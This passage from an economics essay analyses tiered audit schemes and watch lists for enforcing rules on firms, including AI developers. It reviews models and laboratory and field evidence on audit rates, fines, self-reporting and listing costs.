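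D changes in three places. In the numerator, α(p2F2 − p1F1) is the extra amount a compliant firm expects to pay in mistaken fines while it is on the list, where audits are more frequent. In the denominator, the chance of release falls from p2u to p2u(1 − α) because some compliant firms fail their audits by mistake. The last term, p1α, appears because a compliant firm in the base tier may still end up on the list, which narrows the gap between the two positions. Liu derives a cost gap of the same general form in a model where measured emissions include random error.

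The table shows how mistakes change the required listing cost. It keeps the values used so far, with an average stay of ten periods when there are no errors (p2 = 0.5, u = 0.2).

| Miss rate m | False-positive rate α | Listing cost S needed per period | Share of firms on the list although all comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 360 | 0% |
| 20% | 0 | 460 | 0% |
| 20% | 5% | 490 | 5% |
| 20% | 20% | 620 | 20% |
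| 68% | 5% | 1,490 | 5% |

The bottom row uses the 32% detection rate of an auditor who checks only some of a company's controls. Such shallow audits quadruple the burden the list must impose. Moderate errors do much less harm, and they don't ruin the scheme as they would a permanent tier, because a wrongly listed firm gets off the list again. With a 20% miss rate and a 5% false-positive rate, the regulator still gets full compliance with 0.12 audits per firm.

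Mistaken listings burden innocent firms, and slow exit adds to that burden. In that same case, 5% of firms are on the list at any time through no fault of their own, each bearing a burden of about 490 a period. If the regulator instead released firms after every clean audit, only 1% would be on the list, but S would have to be about 1,390. The average burden across all firms would be about 15 a period with quick release and 25 with slow release. A regulator that worries about treating firms unfairly therefore has some reason to prefer a short, harsh listing, although each listed firm would bear more per period.

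False positives make the fine on the list matter even to firms that always comply. With a 5% false-positive rate, a compliant firm still expects to pay some fines while on the list, so a higher fine there gives base-tier firms more reason to stay off it. Liu reports the same pattern in Harford's model, where more inspections and higher penalties in the targeted group lower emissions in both groups. The effect is small here. With S = 0 and a 20% miss rate, increasing the fine on the list from 300 to 3,000 raises the compliance cost that base-tier firms are willing to bear from about 25 to about 49, but they need to bear 200.

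### What could make listing costly

S includes only the costs that a listed firm bears even if it complies. A higher fine for violations committed while listed doesn't count, except for the risk that an audit mistakenly finds a compliant firm in violation.

Losing government business is a natural candidate for a sanction. Cohen lists it among the sanctions that don't involve money changing hands, along with probation, under which a court or agency watches an organization's later conduct, and notes that these can be more or less punitive than fines. The regulator would need to know roughly how much such sanctions would hurt each firm, because a ban on government sales wouldn't deter a company that makes none.

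A regulator could also hold listed firms to a stricter standard, as Harford suggests, and S would then be the extra cost of meeting it. But a listed firm can break the stricter standard too, so the regulator has to audit and fine enough to enforce it. The fine cap that made the original rule hard to enforce also applies here.

Liu includes a fixed cost for every inspected firm, such as the paperwork it has to prepare, so a list with more frequent audits automatically creates some listing cost. With audit rates of 0.1 and 0.5, a listed firm bears an extra 0.4 audits per period. To produce an S of 360, each audit would have to cost the firm 900, or four and a half times its yearly compliance cost if a period is a year. Ordinary factory inspections could not plausibly cost that much. Audits that take up months of senior engineers' time conceivably could, but a regulator that made audits burdensome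 on purpose would also burden firms in the base tier.

The list in Liu's own scheme relies partly on this burden. Her regulator has a fixed number of inspections and lists the firms with the highest measured emissions among those it inspects. A firm that meets the standard can still be listed if others did better. In a simulation with ten firms and four inspections per period, firms made the least total effort to cut pollution when the regulator chose whom to inspect at random. Across her simulations, the best split usually gave the list between half and three-quarters of the inspections. Giving the list a larger share could weaken the effort of firms outside it, because their chance of inspection fell. Liu measures effort and not compliance, so her results don't show that a ranking would get every firm to follow a rule. They do show base-tier firms working harder to stay off a list that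 carries no separate sanction.

Publicity might do more than any of these. Heyes describes a "third wave" of environmental policy, after direct regulation and market-based instruments, that makes firms' environmental records easy to look up so that customers, investors and employees can react. A public watch list does the same for AI developers at almost no cost to the regulator. But the regulator can't choose how strongly those people react, and a firm whose customers don't care about its record has an S close to zero.

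## What weakens tiers

The savings calculated so far depend on a regulator that knows what compliance costs, never runs short of audits and carries out every threat. They also depend on firms being identical and patient. Theorists have relaxed these assumptions one by one, and in some cases tiers then do worse than flat auditing.

### Costs the regulator can't see

Raymond found that Harrington's results may fail when compliance costs differ among firms and are hidden from the regulator. In Liu's summary, the best policy depends on how costs are spread among firms. The thresholds Q1 and Q2 show one way this can happen. Waiving the fine for a first violation raises Q2, so the watch list works on firms with higher costs. But it also sets Q1 to zero, so no firm complies in the base tier, however low its costs. This does no harm if every firm has a cost of 200, because they would all violate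 in the base tier anyway.

Suppose compliance costs half the firms 50 and the other half 200. The table compares flat auditing to the audit rates from the two-group example (0.2 and 0.5, with u = 0.9 and β = 0.9).

| Regime | Compliance, firms with cost 50 | Compliance, firms with cost 200 | Overall | Audits per firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat auditing, fine of 300 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.29 |
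| Tiers, first fine of 50 | 31% | 31% | 31% | 0.29 |
| Tiers, first fine of 300 | 100% | 31% | 65% | 0.25 |

With a light first fine, tiers get less compliance than flat auditing from the same number of audits, because they lead firms with low compliance costs to cheat. Tiers with a heavy first fine give the best result of the three. But the regulator can't always have both a heavy first fine and a high enough Q2. In this example, each unit added to Q1 lowers Q2 by about 1.45. If compliance cost the high-cost firms 300 instead of 200, a first fine of 250 would be just enough to keep the low-cost firms complying, but it would lower Q2 to 295, and the high-cost firms would stop complying altogether.

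Hidden costs also make it risky to set the exit probability u as low as possible. At the lowest workable value, u = 2/9, firms with a cost of 200 comply 64% of the time. If half the firms have a cost of 240, that half never complies, and overall compliance is 32%. Raising u to 0.4 gets those firms to comply, but then every firm leaves the list sooner and complies only 50% of the time. A regulator that could tell the two kinds of firm apart would give each its own exit probability.

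Firms with costs above Q2 never pass an audit, so once listed they stay listed. If 20 firms in 100 are like this, they use up about 30% of all audits, and the regulator gets fines from them but no compliance.

A firm's costs can also change. In *The Harrington Paradox Squared* (Coria and Zhang, 2015), the regulator takes advantage of this and sorts firms by whether they have adopted cleaner technology as well as by their record. This rewards investment that makes compliance easier, and over time more firms in the industry violate less.

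### Identical firms doing different amounts

Harford and Harrington objected in 1991 that tiers make identical firms control their pollution by different amounts. This matters most when a firm can meet a rule partway. Suppose the full cut in pollution costs a firm 200 and half the cut costs 50, because firms make the cheapest cuts first. With two tiers and 50% compliance, half the firms are paying 200 at any time, an average of 100 per firm. A looser rule requiring half the cut from every firm would achieve the same total cut for 50 per firm.

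The looser rule is also easy to enforce. The expected fine only has to reach 50, so with fines capped at 300 the regulator audits each firm at a rate of 0.17. Two tiers need the same audit rate even when firms are extremely patient, and a rate of 0.27 when β is 0.9. On these numbers, the regulator should loosen the rule instead of using tiers.

Tiers do better when the cost of cutting pollution rises less steeply. If half the cut costs 71, enforcing the looser rule takes 0.24 audits per firm, and tiers with very patient firms save 0.07 of those. But tiers also cost each firm 29 more on average, so they lower total costs only if an audit costs the regulator more than about 400, twice what a firm pays to comply. Harford and Harrington judged tiers more favourably when they were combined with an adjusted standard.

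None of this applies to a rule that a firm either meets or doesn't, such as a duty to report an incident. Firms can't all partly comply with such a rule at a lower cost each, and a given compliance rate costs firms the same in total whichever of them comply.

### A fixed number of audits

Harrington's model holds the audit rates fixed, so the number of audits changes with the length of the list. With rates of 0.2 for firms off the list and 0.5 for firms on it, a regulator of 100 firms needs 20 audits a period when the list is empty and 50 when every firm is on it. In practice, budgets and staff determine the number of audits. Liu reports that in the year to August 2007, inspectors in the EPA's southeastern region visited only about 40% of the firms registered under hazardous-waste programmes.

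In the example's normal state, 31 of the 100 firms are on the list and the regulator needs about 29 audits. If it has exactly 29 and a bad year puts 80 firms on the list at once, it would need 44 audits to maintain its rates. If it keeps auditing the base tier at 0.2, it has 25 audits left for the 80 listed firms, a rate of 0.31, and Q2 drops to about 170.

Compliance still costs 200, so the listed firms stop complying. None of them can pass an audit, so none leaves the list, and the remaining base-tier firms join it as audits catch them. The regulator ends up with 100 listed firms and no compliance. If firms expect the current audit rates to last, this happens whenever more than about 60 firms are on the list at once. The regulator could save the scheme by suspending base-tier audits until the list shrinks, but that fails if more than about 83 firms are listed.

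Liu avoids the trap by ranking inspected firms on measured emissions and fixing both the size of the list and the number of inspections in each tier. If the regulator inspects seven listed firms and three others, the seven dirtiest of the ten go on the list for the next period and the three cleanest go to the base tier. As many firms join the list as leave it, so the chance of an audit in each tier stays the same. Firms compete to stay off the list, as workers compete for a promotion.

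She found the best split of inspections by simulation, because inspections come in whole numbers and the model is too complicated to solve directly. The next table gives her baseline results for ten inspections among 100 firms, with every listed firm inspected each period. Effort is how much a firm cuts its emissions, and meeting the standard takes a cut of 0.5.

| Inspections given to the list | Effort of each base-tier firm | Effort of each listed firm | Total effort |
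| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (random inspection) | 0.003 | none listed | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.063 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.162 | 1.60 |
| 7 | 0.003 | 0.277 | 2.22 |
| 9 | 0.0005 | 0.046 | 0.46 |

Moving inspections to the list at first raises effort, because it widens the gap between the tiers and puts more firms that are trying hard into the competition. With ten inspections, the effect reverses when nine go to the list, because only the cleanest of the ten inspected firms then escapes it, and with noisy measurements one firm's extra effort does little to improve its odds. The best number of inspections to give the list was three out of five, four out of six, five out of seven and five out of eight. With ten inspections, the best number stayed at six or seven when the fine, the standard, the cost of being inspected or the measurement noise changed.

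Ranking firms gets more effort from scarce inspections, but the total is still tiny. If all 100 firms met the standard, total effort would be 50, and the best split of inspections achieves 2.2. Even listed firms make only a little over half the cuts the standard requires. With four inspections among ten firms, the best split achieves 0.79 out of a required 5, so having fewer firms helps somewhat but still leaves them far from compliance. Ranking also requires a scale for comparing firms, which a yes-or-no rule doesn't provide. Liu and her thesis adviser, William Neilson, returned to the problem in a later article, *Enforcement Leverage with Fixed Inspection Capacity*.

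### Firms that don't look far ahead

Leverage depends on future consequences, so it is weaker for a firm that cares less about the future. The next table shows the size of this effect. Its second column applies to the two-group example with u = 0.9. The third applies to a list that is costly in itself, with a base-tier audit rate of 0.1 and an average stay of ten periods, where the aim is full compliance from firms with a cost of 200.

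| Discount factor β | Highest cost at which a listed firm complies (Q2) | Listing cost S needed for full compliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 450 | 190 |
| 0.9 | 352.5 | 360 |
| 0.7 | 250 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 202.5 | 1,870 |
| 0 | 150 | no amount is enough |

At β = 0, only the expected fine of 150 counts. A firm with a cost of 200 still complies at β = 0.5, but only because the release probability is as high as 0.9. At the economical setting of u = 2/9, the same firm stops complying when β falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The regulator must choose between lower audit costs and a margin for impatience without knowing β.

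Interest rates are a small part of why a firm discounts the future. If audits come every three years, a firm that discounts by 10% a year has a β of about 0.73 from one audit to the next. If a firm thinks there is a 20% chance each year that a new government will abolish the list, its annual β falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the listing cost needed for full compliance rises from 360 to about 830. A firm that might go bankrupt or be taken over also has reason to discount, as does a manager who expects to leave before the listing does any harm.

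The models also assume that a firm saves the same amount by breaking the rule in every period. A company in a race might gain little from a violation in most years and a great deal in the year of a major release. Suppose the gain is usually 200 but occasionally 600. A list designed for a gain of 200 deters violations in ordinary years but not in the release year, which matters most. Deterring them in both would take a listing cost of about 1,200 per period instead of 360.

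### Threats the regulator doesn't carry out

A listed firm complies because it expects the regulator to carry out the audits and collect the fines. Leverage magnifies the effect of any doubt about this. In the two-group example, each unit of expected fine on the list adds about 2.4 to Q2, since a higher fine also makes release from the list more valuable. If the regulator collects only half of the fines it should, Q2 falls from 352.5 to about 169, and firms with a cost of 200 stop complying. The regulator has to collect at least 58% of the fines to keep these firms complying.

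The scheme also gives the regulator a reason to weaken it. When it works, audits of listed firms find no violations, while every base-tier audit finds one and leads to a token fine or none. An agency that has to justify its budget by the violations it uncovers would move audits from the list to the base tier. That would end the compliance that made audits of listed firms look wasteful. *Weak Enforcement of Environmental Policies* models an agency that doesn't know how much a firm can afford to pay, and shows that fines and investigation rates end up too low. The problem is worse when the agency can't commit in advance to how often it will investigate.

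Firms can also contest enforcement in court. Heyes quotes William Reilly, a former head of the EPA, saying that "four out of every five decisions" he made ended up there. In Kambhu's 1989 model of enforcement, a firm can reduce its fine by cleaning up or by hiring good lawyers, and a stricter standard can make it spend more on lawyers and clean up less. The same could happen with a watch list. A firm facing a listing that will cost it 1,700 has much more reason to fight the audit finding than a firm facing a fine of 300, and the regulator may have to defend every listing in court. Legal costs can also help the regulator. Raymond's *Regulatory Compliance with Costly and Uncertain Litigation* (2004) uses them to explain why firms comply although fines are low.

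### Bargains across rules

The regulator Heyes and Rickman describe deliberately leaves some threats unfulfilled, ignoring a violation of one rule in return for compliance with another. Heyes explains that this backfires when a firm would have complied with both rules for fear of the fines, because the firm will accept the offer and break one of them.

Which effect is larger depends on the fine. Suppose every violation is detected, and a firm's cost of complying with each of two rules is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 400. If the regulator fines every violation 100, firms comply with 25% of their obligations, and dealing raises this to 37.5%. At a fine of 200, firms comply with 50% with or without dealing. At 300, dealing lowers compliance from 75% to 50%. So a regulator with a low fine cap has the most to gain from dealing, unless the cap is so low that firms won't accept the deal.

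Tiers and bargains can interfere with each other. If a developer can stay off the watch list by being helpful on other matters, the regulator can no longer tell much from its record about whether it follows the rule, and other firms learn that listing is negotiable. A regulator could instead count violations of any rule towards a single list, which raises the stakes of each audit.

Evidence on such links is thin. In the third essay of her dissertation, Liu studied Michigan plants subject to both the Clean Air Act and the federal hazardous-waste law. Tougher air enforcement was associated with better compliance with the waste law. This is more consistent with pressure under one law carrying over to the other than with a regulator that routinely trades off enforcement of one against the other, but the test was indirect and covered only one state.

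### Firms that report their own violations

Through self-reports, a regulator could learn about many more firms than it can audit. In one survey that Heyes cites, US state agencies required reports from 28% of air pollution sources and 84% of water pollution sources. He also notes that some firms report honestly without being forced to. Others need an incentive to do so, which a heavy fine can remove.

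Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences?*, conclude that with self-reporting, lower fines can bring higher compliance. As Heyes explains their model, a firm's pollution-control machine sometimes comes unplugged, by accident or on purpose. A firm that reports this has to plug the machine back in, while a firm that keeps quiet can go on polluting. Suppose repair costs 40, an audit comes with probability 0.2 and the fine for a concealed violation is 300. Concealment then costs 60 on average, so the firm reports only if the fine for a reported violation is at most 20. Raising that fine to 50 would leave more machines unplugged. Livernois and McKenna find that, under plausible conditions, a regulator can enforce a given level of pollution at the lowest cost by setting no fine for non-compliance itself, while still punishing firms that hide it.

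A costly watch list discourages firms from reporting their own violations. With the listing cost of 360 used earlier, a firm that reports a violation and goes on the list loses about 1,700 for certain, while a firm that hides it has a one-in-ten chance of losing 2,000, so no firm would report. The regulator therefore has to keep firms off the list when they report violations promptly and correct them, and list those it catches concealing violations.

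Reports also have value of their own, because people can protect themselves from a danger they know about. In an essay in Liu's dissertation, Mary Evans, Scott Gilpatric and Liu build this into a model in which firms pay a tax on the emissions they disclose. A higher tax discourages emissions but also encourages firms to hide them, so the regulator has to balance reducing pollution against getting better information. Earlier models counted only the pollution, so they left out this drawback of harsh penalties.

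### Auditing what firms claim

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an auditor that pays people or firms according to what they report about themselves and checks some of the reports. Its main examples are welfare benefits and loans. The auditor announces in advance how often it will check each kind of report, and it penalizes any lie it detects.

Their solution makes every lie equally unattractive. If a claim is worth v to whoever makes it, the penalty for a false one is P, and the auditor wants no lie to be worth more than w on average, it checks that claim with probability

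(v − w)/P.

Suppose the claims are worth 100, 200 and 300, and the penalty for lying is 300. Someone who honestly makes the lowest claim gets 100, so a lie must be worth slightly less than 100 on average. The auditor therefore hardly ever checks the lowest claim, and checks the other two slightly more than one-third and two-thirds of the time, respectively. If it checked the top claim less often, all liars would make that claim. A regulator that uses tiers therefore has reason to consider what a firm gains from its current claim as well as the firm's record, because a developer with a clean record may have the most to gain by overstating its safeguards.

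Das and colleagues also find that, under their assumptions, the auditor gains no advantage by waiting to see the reports before deciding how often to check. One assumption is that there are so many agents that no single report changes the overall picture, which doesn't hold for ten companies.

The method extends to an auditor with a fixed budget, with every policy judged by the worst outcome that self-interested agents could settle into. This matters because, under a fixed budget, each additional liar lowers the chance that any one of them is audited. Suppose 30 of 100 firms can truthfully make a claim worth 300, the other 70 can truthfully claim only 100, and the regulator can audit 30 of the top claims. If everyone else is honest, a single liar is almost certain to be audited and can expect only about 10, so it does better by claiming its 100. If all 70 lie, the chance of an audit drops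 to 30%, and each lie is worth 210 on average. Both outcomes are stable, and a regulator that plans only for the honest one has no protection if firms come to expect the other.

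## Laboratory experiments with tiered audits

The theory assumes that firms work out the cheapest plan for each tier and stick to it. Enforcement records are poor evidence for testing this, because inspectors learn only whether the firms they visit comply, and violators don't report themselves. In a laboratory, economists set the compliance cost, audit rates and fines, and a computer records every decision, audited or not. The participants are usually students whose pay depends on their choices.

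### Harrington's two tiers with real money

The numbers in the two-tier example come from a laboratory experiment by Cason and Gangadharan. They recruited 114 undergraduates at Purdue University, who chose in each period whether to "comply" or "violate". A computer audited them, fined them and moved them between tiers by Harrington's rules. Each sequence had a 90% chance of continuing after every period, which stands in for a discount factor of 0.9 because release from the watch list is worth nothing if the sequence ends first. Each student made 61 decisions over seven sequences, one for each combination of compliance cost c and exit probability u. The sessions lasted about 45 minutes, and median earnings were $12.75.

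The table shows how often participants broke the rule. Q2 is the highest compliance cost at which a listed participant should comply. In the base tier, theory predicts violation in every row except the top one.

| Compliance cost c | Exit probability u | Threshold Q2 | Predicted violations on the list | Observed violations on the list | Observed violations in the base tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
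| 7 | 0.9 | 352.5 | 0% | 15% | 17% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 352.5 | 0% | 18% | 83% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 172.5 | 0% | 22% | 73% |
| 200 | 0.9 | 352.5 | 0% | 37% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.1 | 172.5 | 100% | 49% | 86% |
| 375 | 0.9 | 352.5 | 100% | 64% | 93% |
| 375 | 0.1 | 172.5 | 100% | 81% | 90% |

The results clearly show enforcement leverage. When compliance cost 200 and exit was easy, participants on the list complied 63% of the time, even though the expected fine was only 150. Making exit harder raised violations on the list at all three of the higher costs, although theory predicts a difference only at 200. Largely as Harrington predicted, most participants cheated in the base tier.

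But the predicted jump from full compliance to none never appeared. At a cost of 200, cutting u from 0.9 to 0.1 should in theory raise violations on the list from 0% to 100%. They rose only from 37% to 49%. With experience, the increase was slightly larger, from 29% to 47% in the last three sequences.

Some violations look like carelessness or curiosity. In the top row, listed participants who broke the rule saved 7 and risked an average fine of 150, yet they broke it 15% of the time, and no less often in later sequences. So even overwhelming incentives would probably not have raised compliance in this experiment much above 85%.

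Because the predicted jump did not appear, a harsh list is less risky than the theory suggests. At a cost of 200, participants in the two tiers combined complied in 30% of their decisions when exit was easy, close to the predicted long-run rate of 31%. When exit was hard, they complied in 42%, although the theory predicts zero. Hard exit kept people on the list, and about half of them complied there even though complying didn't pay. Hard exit also used more audits, about 0.43 per decision compared with 0.31, so compliance per audit was nearly the same.

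Depending on the treatment, between 37% and 70% of participants did not follow any of Harrington's four strategies exactly. When Cason and Gangadharan instead matched each person to the closest strategy, at least two-thirds were consistent with the best one in six of the seven treatments. Every participant violated at least a third of the time and complied at least 15% of the time.

### Mistakes near the threshold

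Cason and Gangadharan explain the missing jump with a model of people who make mistakes, but fewer of them when mistakes are expensive. If plan i is worth Uᵢ in total, a participant chooses it with probability

exp(Uᵢ/μ) / Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ/μ).

μ measures noise in participants' choices. When it is close to zero, people almost always choose the best plan, and when it is very large they choose at random. For a participant on the list, with a compliance cost of 100 and u at 0.1, always complying is worth 3,000, never complying 2,500 and complying only on the list about 3,125, including the income received each period. With μ at 976, the best fit to all the data, the formula gives a 22% chance of never complying, which matches the 22% violation rate among participants on the list in that treatment. With the same μ for all the main treatments, the model's predictions were off by at most 14 percentage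 points. The estimate of μ fell with practice, from 1,144 in the first four sequences to 747 in the last three. Adding risk aversion, which might also have explained the extra compliance, did not improve the fit.

This is a problem for a regulator that follows Harrington's advice to save audits by making listed firms only just prefer to comply. Cason and Gangadharan's model predicts that such a firm complies only about half the time. In the two-tier example, the most economical exit probability for a cost of 200 was 2/9, which in theory gives 64% compliance. If listed firms comply half the time, overall compliance is about 39%. If instead half the firms never comply and the rest follow the theory, it is 32%.

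Flat auditing has the same weakness, since a firm audited exactly two-thirds of the time is also indifferent between complying and violating. Under either scheme the regulator needs a margin above the point of indifference, and the laboratory results suggest it should be wide. With u at 0.9, the threshold exceeded the compliance cost of 200 by 152.5, and more than a third of decisions on the list were still violations.

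### Listing by lottery

Friesen's lottery, which audits nobody in the base tier and lists firms at random, should need fewer audits than Harrington's scheme. She tested this with Jeremy Clark and Andrew Muller in a 2004 experiment that compared both schemes with random audits. They used one compliance cost and one set of enforcement settings for each scheme, and called the choices "Option A" and "Option B" so that feelings about obeying rules would not affect the results. In theory, all three schemes should have produced the same compliance.

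The survey by Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan (2020), in *Complying with Environmental Regulations*, reports that the lottery needed the fewest inspections and random audits the most, as predicted, though only the difference between those two was statistically significant. Compliance was significantly lower under the lottery than under either of the other schemes, so the regulator faced a trade-off between increasing compliance and reducing inspections that the theory had left out. Harrington's scheme did well on compliance per inspection. Participants under it complied 12% of the time in the base tier and 75% on the list, close to the 11% and 63% in Cason and Gangadharan's most similar treatment.

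The lottery may have done poorly because it tells people in the base tier that nobody will check on them. Alm and McKee, in *Audit Certainty, Audit Productivity, and Taxpayer Compliance*, studied what happens when a tax authority announces its audits in advance. Participants who knew that an audit was coming complied more, those who knew they were safe complied less, and overall compliance fell. The fixed-subset policy has the same drawback. Low audit rates deter some people in the laboratory, even where in theory they are too low to deter anyone. Telling seven developers out of ten that they will never face an audit gives up that deterrence.

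### Audits that reach back

After a failed audit, a regulator can audit the violator's earlier years instead of treating the violator more strictly in future. Alm, Cronshaw and McKee (1993) compared both approaches with random tax audits. Both increased compliance significantly, and rules that tied audits to taxpayers' own behaviour did far better than random selection, even when random audits reached half of all taxpayers. A cutoff rule, which audits people who declare less than a set amount, was the most effective but required many audits.

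Backward audits deterred more than forward ones. As Cason and Gangadharan explain, a person facing forward audits can cheat until caught, then avoid further fines by reporting honestly for the two periods in which an audit is certain. Under backward audits, reporting honestly after being caught doesn't help, because the past returns are already on file. The extra loss after getting caught is therefore at most the cost of complying for two periods under forward audits, and the fines for earlier cheating under backward audits.

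Auditing past years also partly offsets the cap on fines. Suppose compliance costs 200, the cap of 300 applies to each year's violation, and every audit covers the current year and the two before it. Each violation then has three chances to be detected. With a discount factor of 0.9, auditing each firm 34% of the time is enough to make every violation unprofitable. For ten developers, that means between three and four audits a year. When audits cover only one year, the required rate is 67%, and a two-tier system like Harrington's could not lower that rate for full compliance.

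Backward audits work only if evidence of past conduct survives. Cason and Gangadharan doubt that they would work for pollution, because regulators can't measure last year's emissions. Tax audits can rely on old records, and so could audits of some safety rules for developers, such as a requirement to run a test before release and keep the results.

Another weakness of backward audits is that compliance can fall just after one. Alm, Cox and Sadiraj (2019), in *Audit State Dependent Taxpayer Compliance*, ran a 20-round tax experiment in Colombia with 122 adults. Each audit covered the current round and the two before it. Participants declared 72% of their income on average. They declared all of it in 57.8% of decisions overall, but in only 49.5% of decisions in the round after an audit. After controlling for other influences, the study estimated that compliance fell by more than 32%.

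A cautious taxpayer has a reason to behave like this. Taxpayers who hid income in earlier rounds have more to fear from the next audit, but after it those rounds no longer count against them. Alm and colleagues therefore recommend higher fines in the period after an audit, which would put everyone the regulator has just audited on something like a watch list.

Other laboratory studies have found the same dip in compliance after an audit when audits cover only one period. Researchers call it the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who shelter in fresh craters because they believe shells don't land twice in the same place. According to *Tax compliance after an audit* (2022), people think another audit is less likely just after they have had one if the tax authority picks its targets at random. When they could lower their risk of an audit by declaring more, they learned to do so, and compliance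 rose after an audit instead. A watch list also ties the risk of an audit to behavior, because a failed audit makes the next one more likely.

### Competing to avoid an audit

A regulator that ranks firms against each other doesn't need to know what compliance costs. Cason, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Regulatory Performance of Audit Tournaments and Compliance Observability*, put 120 students into groups of five for 25 periods. Each student chose how much to produce, which earned money but harmed the whole group, and then how much of that output to report. Reporting cost 0.70 per unit. Each period, the computer audited two students in each group. In half the groups it chose them at random. In the others it estimated each student's output to within 17 units and audited the two whose reports fell furthest below the estimate.

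With the same number of audits, competition cut misreporting to about a third of its level under random audits. It also lowered output, which theory had not predicted, and raised the group's total benefit from 61% to 77% of the maximum. The advantage grew over time because random audits became less effective. Under them, students hid their entire output in fewer than 9% of reports in the first five periods and in over 35% in the last five.

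Students under-reported by smaller amounts, though, but no less often. Between 70% and 90% of them under-reported in a typical period, regardless of how the computer chose whom to audit. Smaller lies still reduce harm when the harm depends on the size of the violation, as it does with pollution. They would help less with a rule that a firm either meets or breaks.

Cason and colleagues also tested publicity by showing students in half the groups photographs of the other members, together with the true output and penalties of those who had been audited. This made no significant difference to output or reporting. When asked afterwards why they reported as they did, 30% of students called financial penalties extremely important, and only 7% said the same of how others saw them. The result is weak evidence of whether a public watch list would lose a company customers, because a classmate's opinion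 is a poor substitute for a cancelled contract, but it does count against relying on embarrassment alone.

Each period of these tournaments started afresh. Gilpatric, Vossler and Liu (2015), in *Using competition to stimulate regulatory compliance*, added a watch list in a scheme closely related to Liu's ranking. The worst audited firm in the base tier moves onto the list, and the best audited firm on the list moves off it. The study compared this with random audits and with a list that firms join by missing a fixed standard, as in Harrington's model.

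Both lists raised compliance significantly above its level under random auditing, but only the competitive list worked for the reasons theory gives. Under the fixed standard, participants did not respond when Gilpatric and colleagues changed the chances of moving between tiers or the cost of undergoing an audit. According to the survey by Cason and colleagues, Gilpatric's team explained that the fixed standard requires each person to solve a hard problem about the distant future, while the benefit of beating a rival is easy to see.

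A list that aims at full compliance relies on its burden to keep base-tier firms honest, but making audits costlier had no such effect in this test. The earlier calculations require much larger listing costs, which would be easier to notice, but none of these experiments tested a burden on that scale.

### When the auditor misses something

In most of these experiments, audits find every violation. In *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, Kasper and Alm varied the share of hidden income that an audit detects. Their 333 participants in Vienna declared income over 28 rounds, knowing each time the chance of an audit and the share it would detect. Some rounds had rare audits that found all hidden income, and others had frequent audits that found less than half.

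Before an audit took place, deterrence depended only on the combined risk of being audited and detected. An 18% chance of a complete audit deterred people about as well as a 60% chance of an audit that would find 30% of hidden income. Each extra percentage point of detection risk raised the share of income declared by about 0.9 points. This supports multiplying the audit rate by the chance of detection, as the arithmetic for shallow audits of AI companies does.

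The quality of an audit also affected later compliance. In the round after an audit that found everything, participants declared about 4 percentage points more than people who had not been audited. Kasper and Alm estimate that an audit that found nothing would lower compliance by about 5 points, though this figure is less certain. The effect lasted only one round and was strongest among people who were already fairly compliant.

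Participants in this experiment knew in advance how good the audits were, so they learned nothing new from a poor one. A company that sees an auditor miss a violation learns something about the quality of audits, and may act on it for years. Kasper and Alm cite studies of American and British tax records in which taxpayers declared less income after an audit had cleared them. A watch list that is easy to leave would make this worse, because a listed firm may also be taken off the list when the auditor misses its violation.

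### Students and companies

In the Colombian experiment, Alm and colleagues found no difference in behaviour between students, workers and unemployed people, so using students is a smaller problem than it might seem. However, none of these subjects ran a company's compliance department, and the amounts at stake were tiny. In Cason and Gangadharan's experiment, a compliance cost of 200 was worth about 13 US cents, and the noise parameter of 976 about 65 cents. A firm with millions at stake and a legal team will presumably make fewer mistakes and be better at finding gaps in a scheme. If students cheat a little less in the base tier than theory predicts, their results may therefore overstate how well companies would behave there.

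The short horizon is harder to overcome. A 90% chance of continuing sets the participants' discount factor, so the experiment can show how people respond to a given amount of patience but not how patient companies are. Sequences lasted about nine periods on average in Cason and Gangadharan's sessions. With u at 0.1, a listed participant who always complied would have waited 20 periods on average for release, so many never saw the reward meant to motivate them. Alm and colleagues found signs that more than a third of their participants didn't look ahead at all, even over 20 rounds. A company's planning department may look further ahead, or its managers may leave before the listing begins to hurt the company.

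A participant also decides alone and carries out the decision personally, whereas in a company, executives may choose to comply while the engineers who do the work cut corners. The survey by Cason and colleagues describes an experiment in which one person paid another to take costly care against accidents. Employers got the other person to take care by tying pay to whether an accident happened. When they relied on a fixed wage and goodwill, the results were worse than when they made the choice themselves.

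Participants also knew their exact odds, while real firms must guess how often a regulator will come and what it will find. There is little evidence on whether known or uncertain odds deter more. The survey cites one experiment in which uncertainty about enforcement significantly reduced violations and another in which it made little difference. The regulator in these studies was a computer program that audited on schedule, collected every fine and never had to defend a listing in court.

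## Pollution records and the Clean Air Act watch list

Environmental inspectors choose which plants to visit, and often pick those that look suspicious. The most heavily inspected plants therefore tend to have the most violations, which could be misread as evidence that inspections cause pollution. To use these records to test a tiered system, researchers have to establish whether regulators treated past violators more strictly, and then whether plants complied better as a result.

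### Stricter treatment after a violation

Helland (1998), in *The Enforcement Of Pollution Control Laws*, found that regulators treated US pulp and paper mills more strictly for only one quarter after a violation. In a tiered system, this penalty period would correspond to one quarter on the watch list.

Such a short stay deters little unless the treatment is harsh. In the earlier example, where being listed is itself a burden, a burden of 360 per period was enough when firms stayed listed for ten periods. If every listing ended after one period, the burden would have to be about 1,890. And if the strict treatment lapses after a quarter whatever the mill does, the prospect of release gives a listed mill no reason to comply.

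Helland also found that economic conditions in the surrounding community affected inspections, which he took as a sign that targeting lets interest groups influence them. Two mills with the same record could face different treatment because one was in a poorer town. But inspections that caught a violation encouraged mills to report their own violations later. Helland suggests that firms do this to show they are willing to cooperate, which makes sense when a violation leads to one bad quarter rather than a long listing.

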